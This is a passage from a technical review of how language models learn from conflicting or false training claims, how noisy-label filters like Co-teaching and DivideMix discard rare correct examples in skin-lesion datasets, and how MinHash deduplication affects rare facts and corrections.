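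- When the choice depended on the last digits of two or three numbers, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49%.
- When the choice followed a formula using every number in the problem, which the models failed to learn, the share was 54.8%, almost the same as with a random choice.

The gap between random and easily predicted errors was just as large at 3.08 billion parameters, with shares of 56.6% and 43.7%.

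A share below 50% doesn't prove that the models favoured the false system. Their predictions on the arithmetic may have been less certain because the two corpora contained different problems. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still held 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the corpus's rule selected.

Even so, the experiment suggests that errors should count as "scattered" only if a model can't learn to predict them. A scanner that misreads every 7 as a 1 produces many different wrong numbers, which look unrelated in a list. But if a model can learn when each error occurs, the errors behave more like an organized falsehood.

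### From arithmetic to isolated facts

All of Krestnikov's evidence for a preference comes from mathematics, and the method is hard to extend because it requires a list of every possible wrong answer, which is rarely possible in natural language. Wikipedia paragraphs with a single name to replace had about 2,800 alternatives, and even a model trained on error-free text gave the right name only 5.6% of the total probability. The models are also small, with at most about 3 billion parameters. The largest trained on less than one full pass of its data, with two runs per condition.

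Mathematics also gives true answers an advantage that many facts lack. Correct solutions all follow the same rules, so thousands of other problems help to teach each answer, whereas nothing else in a corpus implies a minor composer's birthplace. In Abreu and colleagues' experiment, where most of the facts were isolated in this way, accuracy at temperature 1 was close to the frequency of the correct answer. It is therefore safer to assume that a model won't favor an isolated fact for being true, in which case the fact's survival depends on whether any single falsehood is more common.

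The same condition determines which passages a loss-based filter discards. Suppose 20 of 100 passages give the true answer and the model matches these frequencies, so the loss on the truth is 1.6. As before, if the other 80 passages agree on one falsehood, small-loss selection discards the truth, making its existing disadvantage worse. If they give 80 different wrong answers, the loss on each is 4.6, and the filter discards the errors. If they give four wrong answers in 20 passages each, every loss is 1.6 and the filter can't distinguish the truth from the errors. So small-loss selection can preserve a true claim that most of the data contradicts, but only if each wrong answer is rarer than the true one.

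### Falsehoods added to a trained model

Developers often continue training an existing model on newer text. If that text contradicts a fact the model has already learned, the earlier training might keep the model from adopting the falsehood. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested this in *Layer of Truth* with well-known facts, each paired with one plausible falsehood (such as "the capital of France is Paris" and "the capital of France is Marseille"). They continued training four models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text made up entirely of such statements.

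When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55%. Typically, 25–35% of answers matched neither version. If we exclude those, using the middle of that range, false answers made up roughly 10%, 43% and 80–90% of the rest, not far from their share of the new data. Years of text saying that Paris is the capital protected the true answer only modestly against a short, concentrated run of contradictions. When all the statements were false, the models' preferences began to shift after about 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

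A model trained on conflicting answers may retain the one it doesn't give. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained models on two biographies of each of 1,000 invented people, differing in one detail such as the university. They compared these with models trained on only one version. Both kinds of model moved towards a confident answer through most of their layers. In the last few layers, the models trained on conflicting biographies became uncertain again, while the others grew more confident. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate circuits may store the two versions and compete late in the computation.

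Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, show that models can still use a fact after training that contradicts it. They trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. When tested directly, the models ranked the false capital above the true one 96–100% of the time. The models also played a guessing game with a fixed program, which had a list of eight cities that the model never saw in full. The program asked the model seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was in a given group of four, then picked the city that best fitted the answers. It picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often after false training than after training on true statements. With one 8-billion-parameter model, it still found the true capital 88% of the time, down from 96%.

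A wrong direct answer is therefore poor evidence that the fact is gone, and a right one doesn't prove that it is intact. With 500 false statements per capital, 26 of the 63 games that switched from the true capital to the false one in the smallest model involved facts the model still got right when asked directly. Further training on true statements restored the direct answers but not the decisions in the game.

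The same study includes a real case from Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, when Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. The police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit deliberately. Models trained on the posts asserted arson arrests, often without the number, in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected posts and 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. When Tian and Rizoiu changed the count in the posts to 24 but kept the misleading wording, the models still asserted the arrests.

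### Which sources models learn from

So far, the competing claims have differed only in how often they appear. Real sources also differ in reliability, and a model that could recognize a reliable source might give its claims more weight than their frequency warrants. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for media literacy in language models, points out that training documents usually come with no record of their source, so models have to tell sources apart mainly by style.

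Style does affect which of two conflicting claims a model favors. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, with five texts for each version. When one version was in the style of a newspaper and the other in the style of a novel, the model gave the newspaper's claim the higher probability 64% of the time. Newspaper style beat social media style 61% of the time, and correct spelling beat poor spelling 60% of the time. This preference could help a true minority claim that appears in formal, well-edited text, but it would help a false claim in such text just as much.

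Li and colleagues trace the preference for newspapers to agreement with the rest of the data. They added texts that supported one side or the other about some of the people, then tested the model on different people, for whom the two sides were equal in number. The preference vanished when the added texts supported both styles equally, and it reversed when they supported the novels nine to one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a related effect using random strings as source labels. If statements with one label had agreed with other training data and statements with another had not, the model later absorbed new statements with the first label more readily. The effect was small and first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters.

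In both studies, a source gains credibility by agreeing with other text, whether or not that text is true. A source that usually agrees with the rest of the corpus could therefore lend some credibility to a claim that no other source makes, but a source that is right on many questions where most others are wrong would lose credibility. Neither experiment measured whether credibility gained this way can outweigh a large majority of text against a claim.

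Some evidence comes from conflicts in a model's prompt rather than its training data. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on pairs of conflicting claims about invented people, places and products. The models generally favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But when a social media user's claim appeared twice, all 13 switched to it, even though the same user was named both times. When the claim appeared once under two users' names, the models stayed with the government's version. Repeating the text shifted their answers by about 30 percentage points, while adding a second supporter without repeating the text shifted them by about 6.

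## Small-loss selection and label correction on skin-lesion images

Medical images are a hard test for loss-based filters because doctors disagree about diagnoses, so some labels are wrong, and a few common conditions usually account for most of the images. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) ran ten noise-robust methods on seven medical collections and, for some of the methods, recorded which correctly labeled images were discarded. Two of these methods, Co-teaching and DivideMix, are templates for many others.

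### How Co-teaching selects images

Co-teaching trains two networks with the same design but different random starting parameters. For each small batch of training images:

1. Each network computes its loss on every image in the batch.
2. Each network picks the images with the lowest losses.
3. Each network updates its parameters using only the images that the other one picked.

A network that selected its own training data would keep reinforcing its early mistakes. Two networks with different starting points make partly different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's.

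A schedule sets how many images the networks pick. In pass T over the data, the share is

R(T) = 1 − min(εT/Tₖ, ε),

where ε is the estimated share of wrong labels and Tₖ is the number of passes over which the selection tightens. With ε at 20% and Tₖ at 10, the networks use 98% of each batch in the first pass and 80% from the tenth pass on. A batch of 128 images then loses about 26.

This quota is not set per class, so a class can lose all its images. Swapping picks between the two networks doesn't prevent this, because both learn from the same unbalanced data and tend to have high losses on rare classes. An image that neither network picks has no effect on their parameters, so its loss is unlikely to fall.

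### How DivideMix splits and relabels

Co-teaching needs an estimate of the share of wrong labels, which developers rarely have. DivideMix instead works out a split from the losses. After some ordinary training, it rescales the losses to run from 0 to 1 and fits two bell curves to them, one for low losses and one for high. The probability that an image with loss ℓ belongs to the low-loss group is

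w = φ₁N(ℓ; μ₁, σ₁) / [φ₁N(ℓ; μ₁, σ₁) + φ₂N(ℓ; μ₂, σ₂)],

where φ is a group's share of the images and N is the height of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose the low-loss group has 80% of the images, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the high-loss group has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Then w is 0.77 for a loss of 0.3 and 0.13 for a loss of 0.4. With a cutoff of 0.5, DivideMix trusts the first image's label and distrusts the second's.

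DivideMix keeps the suspect images but replaces their labels with the networks' predictions. It first sharpens these predictions by squaring each probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Like Co-teaching, it trains two networks, and each network's losses determine which images the other treats as suspect.

DivideMix's mixture model splits the whole dataset into only two groups by loss, clean and mislabelled. It has no separate group for correctly labelled images from rare classes, so it treats them as mislabelled if their losses are high.

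### How relabelling confirms itself

Suppose a half-trained model is given a correctly labelled image of a dermatofibroma, a small benign skin growth, and assigns a probability of 0.7 to "mole" and 0.3 to "dermatofibroma". The loss is 1.2, much higher than for a typical mole, so DivideMix replaces the label. After sharpening, the new label is 0.84 mole and 0.16 dermatofibroma. If the model learns to match each new label, the next one is 0.97 mole, and the one after that is 0.999 mole.

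Once a correctly labelled dermatofibroma has been relabelled as a mole, the image has a low loss on its new label, so the loss no longer indicates a mistake. The dermatofibroma class has also lost an example and the mole class has gained one, which makes the remaining dermatofibromas look more like moles to the model. The same process would have removed a real labelling error just as efficiently. Relabelling reinforces whatever the model predicts when the data are split, which early in training is often the common class.

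Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Long-Tailed Learning Under Label Noise*, tested how relabelling affects rare classes on a version of CIFAR-100 in which half of the labels were wrong and the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. Replacing suspect labels with the model's predictions raised overall accuracy from 14.8% to 18.6%, but accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 images fell from 3.4% to 2.3%. In both cases, rare classes got extra weight late in training. Without it, relabelling raised accuracy on the rare classes from 0.04% to 0.89%. So relabelling doesn't always hurt rare classes, and these models had learned very little about them with or without it.

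DivideMix has one safeguard, a penalty that pushes the model's average prediction towards an equal share for every class. Wei and colleagues say this penalty is why DivideMix handled classes of unequal size better than a competing method.

### What Co-teaching discarded

Ma and colleagues' skin-lesion dataset, DermaMNIST, comes from HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 close-up photographs.

| Diagnosis | Images | Share |
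|---|---|---|
| Mole | 6,705 | 66.9% |
| Melanoma | 1,113 | 11.1% |
| Benign keratosis | 1,099 | 11.0% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 514 | 5.1% |
| Actinic keratosis | 327 | 3.3% |
| Vascular lesion | 142 | 1.4% |
| Dermatofibroma | 115 | 1.1% |

The training set contains about 70% of the images, including roughly 4,700 moles, 100 vascular lesions and 80 dermatofibromas. Ma and colleagues gave about 20% of the training images wrong labels. To make the errors plausible, they trained a separate classifier on correctly labelled images and drew each wrong label in proportion to the probabilities the classifier assigned to the other diagnoses. This is called instance-dependent noise, because the likely error depends on the image.

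Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labelled moles. Early in training, it discarded every correctly labelled dermatofibroma and vascular lesion, and its accuracy on both classes was zero. In the other four classes, it kept most of the correctly labelled images but also many mislabelled ones.

The loss distributions explain this. Among moles, correct labels had much lower losses than wrong labels. In the smaller classes, some correctly labelled images had higher losses than wrong labels, and correctly labelled dermatofibromas and vascular lesions had higher losses than most of the wrong labels in the dataset. A cutoff loose enough to keep these images would also have let in most of the wrong labels. The two classes make up only about 180 of the 7,008 training images, so a filter that drops a fifth of the data can easily discard all of them.

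Images from common classes also get mislabelled as rare ones. With 20% noise, about 940 moles have a wrong label, while only about 64 dermatofibromas have the right one. If 7% of the mislabelled moles were labelled as dermatofibromas, they would outnumber the correctly labelled dermatofibromas. Wrong labels can therefore outnumber correct ones in a rare class even when most labels in the dataset are correct.

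Ma and colleagues also examined DISC, which sets a separate threshold for each image. The threshold is a moving average of the highest probability the model assigns to any class for that image. DISC accepts the recorded label only if its probability is above the threshold, and it relabels some of the images it rejects. DISC also discarded every correctly labelled dermatofibroma early in training. In most other classes, the images it selected were mostly labelled correctly, but it used fewer correctly labelled images as training went on.

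DISC did better than any other method on moles, a class the model already classified well. Label correction worked as intended there: DISC relabelled the mislabelled moles, so it trained on nearly every mole with the correct label.

### Which methods did better

The methods that did best with 20% noise kept every image. CDR identifies the parameters that matter most for fitting correct labels and holds back updates to the others. SCE adds a second term to the loss that makes training less sensitive to wrong labels. The table gives average accuracy over the last five passes.

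| Method | Suspect images | 20% wrong labels | 50% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Kept | 80.0% | 55.4% |
| CDR | Kept | 82.0% | 57.8% |
| SCE | Kept | 77.4% | 57.2% |
| DISC | Some relabelled | 79.5% | 68.2% |
| Co-teaching | Dropped | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| DivideMix | Relabelled | 66.7% | 66.9% |

With 20% label noise, CDR beat ordinary training on every class. SCE's accuracy peaked at 82.2% during training, then fell as the network fitted more of the wrong labels. Co-teaching and DISC did worse than ordinary training on most classes other than moles. The non-mole classes include dermatofibromas and vascular lesions, which are usually harmless, but also melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, which are cancers.

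A program that called every lesion a mole would score about 67%. DivideMix scored about the same at both noise levels, and at 50% noise only DISC scored higher. At 50% noise, DISC and Co-teaching beat ordinary training by 10 points or more overall but did worse on most classes other than moles.

Another of the collections, PathMNIST, helps isolate the effect of class size. It has nine types of tissue from bowel-cancer slides, in roughly equal numbers. With 20% noise, Co-teaching, DISC and CDR all beat ordinary training on every class. Ma and colleagues then trimmed the classes until the largest had 100 times as many images as the smallest. Co-teaching and DISC still had higher overall accuracy than ordinary training (87.6% and 88.2%, against 82.5%), but they did worse than ordinary training on the small classes. CDR still beat ordinary training on every class. The trimming also made the dataset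 smaller, but that alone wouldn't explain why only the selection methods fell behind on small classes.

The noise in these tests is artificial. DRTiD, a set of retinal photographs, has real errors in its training labels, which came from community health workers, while its test labels came from expert consensus. The labels grade diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. DISC recognized the first grade, a normal eye, but had almost zero accuracy on the others. Co-teaching matched ordinary training on the first three grades and failed completely on the two most severe.

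### Trying neglected images again

A single correctly labeled example can be indistinguishable from a mislabeled one, but even the smallest class in DermaMNIST has dozens of training images, and the raw loss leaves out much of what they have in common.

The simplest fix is to account for uncertainty about images the networks have rarely selected. Xia and colleagues rank images by their average loss over several recent passes, minus an allowance for this uncertainty. In one version, the allowance is proportional to √(log(4t)/n), where t is the number of losses in the average and n is how often the networks have selected the image. This gives rarely selected images another chance to be used. Once the networks train on such an image, its loss should fall fairly quickly if its label is correct and more slowly if the label is wrong.

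Xia and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes, after cutting five of the ten classes in each dataset to 1% of their size, so that these five made up about 1% of the images. On the digits, the rare classes made up 0.05–0.12% of the images Co-teaching selected, compared with 0.37–0.60% for one version of the new method. With 10% noise, the new method's accuracy was nearly 30 points higher than that of the competing methods. On the clothes, the gain was about 5 points. Half of the test images came from the rare classes, so much of the improvement was probably on those classes.

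Neglected images with wrong labels get the same allowance, and a network that trains on them may memorize the errors. Xia and colleagues therefore start with a small allowance and tune it on held-out data, which also contains wrong labels. Their method seems to help mainly when classes differ in size. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on datasets with classes of equal size, where Xia and colleagues' method averaged 75.8% and Co-teaching averaged 76.0%.

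### Comparing images within a class

Part of the problem is that Co-teaching and DivideMix compare every image with the whole dataset. RoLT, by Wei and colleagues, compares each image only with others that share its label. It averages the network's features for these images to get a class prototype and fits a two-component mixture to the images' distances from it, which splits the class into a closer and a farther group. It then recalculates the prototype from the closer group and splits the class again. A dermatofibroma that the model mistakes for a mole can still be close to other dermatofibromas.

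On CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, these distances gave an average AUC of 0.95 for classes with more than 100 images and 0.83 for classes with fewer than 20. With 50% noise, the average AUCs were 0.92 and 0.74. So distance still separates right from wrong labels in rare classes, though less well than in common ones.

RoLT also relabels suspect images more cautiously. The new label gives a quarter of its weight each to the class the model predicts, the class with the nearest prototype and the recorded class, and splits the last quarter equally among all classes. With seven classes, if an image is recorded as dermatofibroma and is nearest to that prototype, but the model predicts "mole", the new label is 54% dermatofibroma and 29% mole. In the test where ordinary relabelling cut accuracy on rare classes from 3.4% to 2.3%, this version raised it to 6.2%, though the model still got about 94% of rare-class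 images wrong.

Because RoLT always fits two groups, it flags some images as suspect even when every label is correct, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. A more serious problem arises when a rare class contains many wrong labels. If most of the images labelled "dermatofibroma" are moles, the prototype resembles a mole, and the real dermatofibromas are far from it.

This may be why RoLT did badly in one test in Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *Label-Noise Learning with Intrinsically Long-Tailed Data*. On web images with 20% noise, RoLT scored 22.6%, while ordinary training scored 40.4%. RoLT did better than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with real human labelling errors, scoring 75.2% against 60.4%. In both tests, the largest class had about ten times as many images as the smallest.

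Lu and colleagues' method, TABASCO, combines two scores. The first depends on how strongly the model favours another class over the recorded label. Suppose a real dermatofibroma and a mislabelled mole are both labelled "dermatofibroma", and the model gives that label a probability of 0.1 for each, so both have a loss of 2.3. If the model's highest probability for any class is 0.3 for the first image, but it gives the second a probability of 0.85 for "mole", the second label is more suspect. TABASCO multiplies a measure of disagreement between the prediction and the label by the ratio of the highest probability to that of the recorded label, up to a cap. Before the cap, the ratio would be 3 for the first image and 8.5 for the second. This doesn't help with a real dermatofibroma that the model confidently classifies as a mole.

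The second score is an image's distance from its class's prototype, which is built only from images with confident predictions. Since this prototype may come from wrong labels, TABASCO checks whether it nearly matches another class's prototype. If it does, TABASCO treats the class with fewer confident images as the one containing the errors, and treats the images farther from that class's prototype as correctly labelled. This rule relies on fewer than half of a class's images having been mislabelled as one other class. TABASCO scored 50.2% on the web images and 80.6% on CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors, but these figures are for all classes combined, not the rare ones.

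### A separate threshold for each class

Confident learning, by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, allows for a model being less sure about some classes than others by giving each class its own threshold. The threshold is the average probability the model gives that class on images with that label, measured on images held out of training. Suppose the thresholds are 0.9 for moles and 0.3 for dermatofibromas, and the model gives a correctly labelled dermatofibroma probabilities of 0.6 for "mole" and 0.35 for "dermatofibroma". Going by the highest probability, the image looks mislabelled. Confident learning counts the label as correct, because 0.35 is above the threshold for dermatofibromas and 0.6 is below the threshold for moles.

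Wrong labels can lower the thresholds too. If so many moles are labelled "dermatofibroma" that the average for that class drops to 0.1, a mislabelled mole with probabilities of 0.85 for "mole" and 0.12 for "dermatofibroma" will also pass.

Ma and colleagues added class thresholds to DISC and DivideMix to admit more images from small classes. Their printed formula gives the largest class the bound intended for the smallest, presumably by mistake. They also changed early training and the loss. Together, the changes raised DISC's final accuracy on the retinal photographs from 45.2% to 57.2% and DivideMix's from 41.1% to 50.7%, but the thresholds may not have caused the gains. These figures also measure overall accuracy, not accuracy on rare classes.

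### Tracking confidence over time

An image's loss can be high but still falling. Pan and colleagues' method, Confidence Tracking, looks for such images by measuring after each training pass the gap between the model's probability for the recorded label and its probability for each other class. It accepts an image if all the gaps are growing.

To decide whether a gap is growing, the method uses the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of passes. S is the number of pairs in which the later gap is larger, minus the number in which it is smaller. For n passes and a positive S, the test statistic is

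Z = (S − 1) / √[n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18].

Suppose the gap between "dermatofibroma" and "mole" rises from −0.60 to −0.40 over six passes, increasing each time. The gap is then higher at the later pass in all 15 pairs of passes, so Z is 2.63, above the cutoff of 2.33 that Pan and colleagues use. If the gaps to the other classes also pass the test, the method accepts the label, even though the model still scores "mole" higher.

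Confidence Tracking adds the images it selects to those selected by another method. On CIFAR-100, combining it with a loss mixture like DivideMix's raised the selected share of correctly labelled images from 69% to 82%. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rose from 76.9% to 78.5%. Confidence Tracking helped most when errors followed a pattern, such as trucks labelled as cars, while the loss alone already catches most random errors.

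These datasets have classes of equal size, so the results show that the method rescues hard images but don't show whether it rescues rare classes. The method assumes that correct labels dominate early training. In an unbalanced dataset, however, the many moles may raise the probability of "mole" on a dermatofibroma faster than the few dermatofibromas raise the probability of the correct label. The trend would then count against the correct label. Late in training, as the network begins to memorize wrong labels, the trend can also favour those labels, and Pan and colleagues say their method would then accept them. In their tests, combining the method with another filter kept wrong labels from dominating for most of training.

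### Varying the doubtful images

More data should help with rare images but not with random wrong labels. D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, tried to exploit this difference without collecting new data. They used augmentation, training the model on random crops and mirror images of the existing images.

They built versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 20% of the images had random wrong labels and another 20% were atypical. In one version, atypical images appeared once and typical images appeared twice. In another, the atypical images were those that scored low on a published measure of consistency with the rest of the data. Training augmented every image for three passes. After that, targeted augmentation altered only the 20% of images whose recorded labels had the lowest probabilities.

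Without augmentation, atypical and mislabelled images became harder to tell apart during training. Augmenting every image separated them well until late in training, when the network began to memorize wrong labels. Targeted augmentation kept them separate throughout, probably because atypical images soon left the lowest fifth, so most of the augmented images were mislabelled, and images that keep changing are harder to memorize.

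| Dataset | No augmentation | All images | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, atypical by frequency | 60.7% | 67.7% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, atypical by consistency | 72.1% | 77.0% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100, atypical by frequency | 36.7% | 54.3% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-100, atypical by consistency | 42.7% | 60.4% | 56.4% |

Targeted augmentation gave the best test accuracy on CIFAR-10, but augmenting every image worked better on CIFAR-100, perhaps because CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class and even typical ones benefit from variation. Typical images were also only twice as common as atypical ones, whereas DermaMNIST has almost 60 moles for every dermatofibroma. Mirroring an image of one dermatofibroma also adds little information about what other patients' dermatofibromas look like.

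### Estimating rarity separately

Factory inspection systems face a similar problem, though they train without labels. They learn what normal products look like from photographs that include some defective items. One system discards the most unusual 15% of image patches to remove the defects, but *TailedCore* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that this also removes most patches from rare products.

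TailedCore measures rarity and error at different scales, because a scratch changes a small part of a photograph while a rare product makes the whole photograph unusual. It uses a description of the whole image to estimate how many others show the same product, then puts back all the patches from products with very few images. It assumes that every photograph of a rare product shows an item without defects, so if an item is scratched, the system learns the scratch as normal.

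## Deduplication of web corpora

The methods discussed so far discard or relabel examples that look unusual. Deduplication instead discards text that closely resembles other text in the corpus, so it keeps a fact that appears on only one page with no near-copies. It puts a fact at risk if a model can learn it only through repetition, or if one page states it correctly and that page's near-copies get it wrong.

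Most corpora for language models come largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots collected since 2007. The same page can appear in dozens of snapshots, and mirror sites, reprints and templates add more copies.

### How the methods find copies

Exact deduplication computes a short number, called a hash, from each document's text and keeps one document per hash. Identical texts have the same hash, but changing a single comma produces a different one, so this method misses near-copies.

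MinHash is the usual way to find them. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe the settings they used for FineWeb, an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens:

1. Split each page into overlapping five-word sequences.
2. Hash every sequence with 112 different hash functions, and record the smallest value each function gives on that page.
3. Divide the 112 recorded values into 14 buckets of 8.
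4. Treat two pages as copies if all 8 values agree in at least one bucket.
5. Group matching pages into clusters and keep one page from each, chosen at random.

Let s be the overlap between two pages, meaning the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. Under any one hash function, each of these sequences is equally likely to have the smallest value. The two recorded values agree if that sequence is on both pages, which has probability s. All 8 values in a bucket agree with probability s⁸, and all 14 buckets fail to match with probability (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, so

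P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

The probability that two pages match is 5% for an overlap of 0.5, 56% for 0.7, 77% for 0.75, 92% for 0.8 and 98.8% for 0.85. Clustering can also group two pages that don't match each other if both match a third.

### The original case for removing copies

Developers still cite *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) as the reason to deduplicate. Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs more than 61,000 times in C4, a widely used web corpus. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 and on two deduplicated versions, one with near-copies of whole pages removed and the other with repeated passages of 50 tokens or more removed. After one pass over the data, 1.9% of the tokens that the model trained on the original C4 generated without a prompt belonged to long passages copied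 word for word from the training data, compared with 0.19% and 0.14% for the other two models. Deduplication didn't make the models worse at predicting new text overall, and sometimes made them better.

Lee and colleagues say they did not investigate the harms of deduplication. They note that answering factual questions without a reference text requires memorization. They add that the repeated part of a passage is sometimes its attribution, in which case a model trained on the deduplicated text would learn the claim without its source.

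"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" gives examples of near-copies, some of which state different facts in the same template. Two airline pages share almost every word, but one advertises about six flights a week from Halifax to Basel and the other about seven from Maui to Dubrovnik. Two Wikipedia pages list the winners of different Hum Awards. Obscure facts such as match results are often published in templates, and dropping one of two similar pages can remove facts that the other doesn't contain. But the method flagged only 0.39% of Wikipedia's training pages, compared with 3% of C4 and nearly 14% of a news corpus.

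### Which pages gain exposure

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages of equal length but only 250 distinct ones, so that each distinct page appears four times on average. A developer trains on 1,000 pages' worth of text, with or without deduplication. Without it, the model sees each distinct page as often as it appears in the corpus. With it, the model sees all 250 pages four times. A page that appeared once goes from one exposure to four, while a page that appeared 20 times drops from 20 exposures to four. In general,

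exposures after / exposures before = average number of copies / this page's number of copies.

Deduplication therefore favours the long tail, unlike small-loss selection. But it increases every unique page's share of the corpus by the same ratio, so a spam page that appears once gains as much as a local historian's notes.

Losing copies matters little for well-known facts, which many pages state in different words. It matters more for a rare fact that is repeated only in reprints, such as a minor composer's birthplace in one encyclopedia entry that 20 sites have copied.

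### Repetition and forgetting

Repeated documents "add no new knowledge" to a corpus, which is the standard view given in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), but a model may need to read a fact more than once to learn it.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how much a model learns each time it sees a passage. They resumed training OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and inserted passages about invented subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. The model saw 40 passages ten times in identical words, 40 passages ten times in different words, and 40 passages once, with repeated exposures 100 training steps apart. After each step, they measured the probability the model gave to the correct endings of test sentences.

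The probability rose soon after each exposure and then sank, but the gains from repeated exposures added up. The share of the gain that remained, R, fell in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of training time:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log(t₂/t₁).

For a model partway through training, a was 0.25 for sentences from passages repeated word for word and 0.21 for sentences from paraphrased passages. With base-10 logarithms, this means the model lost about a quarter of the original gain in the first case, and a fifth in the second, with each tenfold increase in time. Identical copies produced larger immediate gains, but the model forgot them faster, so the two groups were at a similar level by step 2,000. Exact copies did teach the model facts, but varied wording made the knowledge last longer.

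Chang and colleagues extended these lines until none of the gain remained. They hypothesize that a model can't learn a fact that recurs less often than this, however long training lasts, and they call the longest workable interval the learnability threshold. For the 7-billion-parameter model, most estimates of the threshold's logarithm, in tokens, are around 11. The base must be 10, since a natural logarithm of 11 would mean less text than a single training step uses. The threshold would then be about 100 billion tokens, although the estimates range from 70 billion to just over a trillion. In a run of 6 trillion tokens, a fact would need about 60 evenly spaced appearances to stay within a threshold of 100 billion. A page with 60 copies would just meet this condition, and deduplication could leave far too few copies to meet it.

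These figures are rough. The measurements cover only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure, and the threshold is an extrapolation to more than ten times that number. Chang and colleagues also expect the threshold to vary between facts, depending, for instance, on how many related facts the corpus contains. They tracked probabilities rather than the model's answers.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for lost knowledge more directly in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They used MinHash to remove near-copies of whole pages from an educational web corpus, then compared ways of treating repeated lines and sentences. They trained every model on the same number of tokens. Natural Questions and TriviaQA test factual knowledge.

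| Training text | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 25.9 | 78.8 | 51.9 |
| MinHash only | 27.7 | 77.9 | 51.5 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each passage | 24.3 | 77.4 | 52.1 |
| MinHash, then a variable number of copies | 28.1 | 78.9 | 52.9 |

Compared with MinHash alone, keeping one copy of each passage lowered the two knowledge scores by 3.3 and 0.6 points. The average score still rose, partly because one mathematics score increased by nearly 5 points, so the average alone doesn't show the loss. This evidence is only suggestive, because there is no estimate of how much the scores vary between training runs and the tests don't measure obscure facts separately.

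The variable method keeps most copies of passages that are short and moderately common. For a passage of L characters that occurs C times, with L below 512, it sets the number of copies to

1 + (C × 0.97^(C−1) − 1) × (1 − L/512), rounded up.

If a 100-character sentence occurs 4 times, the deduplication step keeps all 4 copies. It keeps 11 copies if the sentence occurs 33 times, 5 if it occurs 100 times, and 1 if it occurs 500 times. A later step restores some of the deleted text to avoid breaking up documents.

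### A corrected page among its copies

Suppose someone copies a 500-word page and corrects one word. Each version has 496 five-word sequences, five of which contain the changed word. The pages therefore share 491 of 501 distinct sequences, an overlap of 98%. With FineWeb's settings, MinHash has about a 3 in a trillion chance of failing to match them.

If 19 copies of a document contain an error, one contains the correction, and deduplication keeps one copy at random, the correction has a 5% chance of being kept. That equals its share of the copies before deduplication, but the model now trains on only one version. Without deduplication, a model that reproduces the proportions in its corpus would give the correction a probability of 0.05 and would never produce it at temperature 0. Over many such clusters, deduplication would leave only the correct version in about one in 20 and only the error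 in the rest.

Suppose two more pages, written independently, also give the correct version. Before deduplication, three pages are right and 19 are wrong. Afterwards, at least two are right and at most one is wrong. The correct version is now in the majority because only the error had spread by copying. Deduplication can also put an error in the majority. If 19 newspapers reprint an accurate agency report, it counts once after deduplication, while posts by three bloggers who misremember it in their own words count three times.

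A correction is less likely to be removed as a duplicate if it comes with an explanation. Adding a 200-word note to the corrected 500-word page lowers its overlap with the original to about 0.7 and the chance of a MinHash match to about 56%. Adding 500 words lowers the chance to about 5%. Shortening the page helps much less, since MinHash would still match a one-word correction on a 40-word page to the original about 79% of the time.

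Wang and colleagues' method puts corrected figures at particular risk because it replaces dates, prices and statistics with placeholders before comparing passages. It therefore treats two sentences that differ only in a number as copies. When it has to drop some copies, it keeps those that come first by document identifier, an order unrelated to accuracy.

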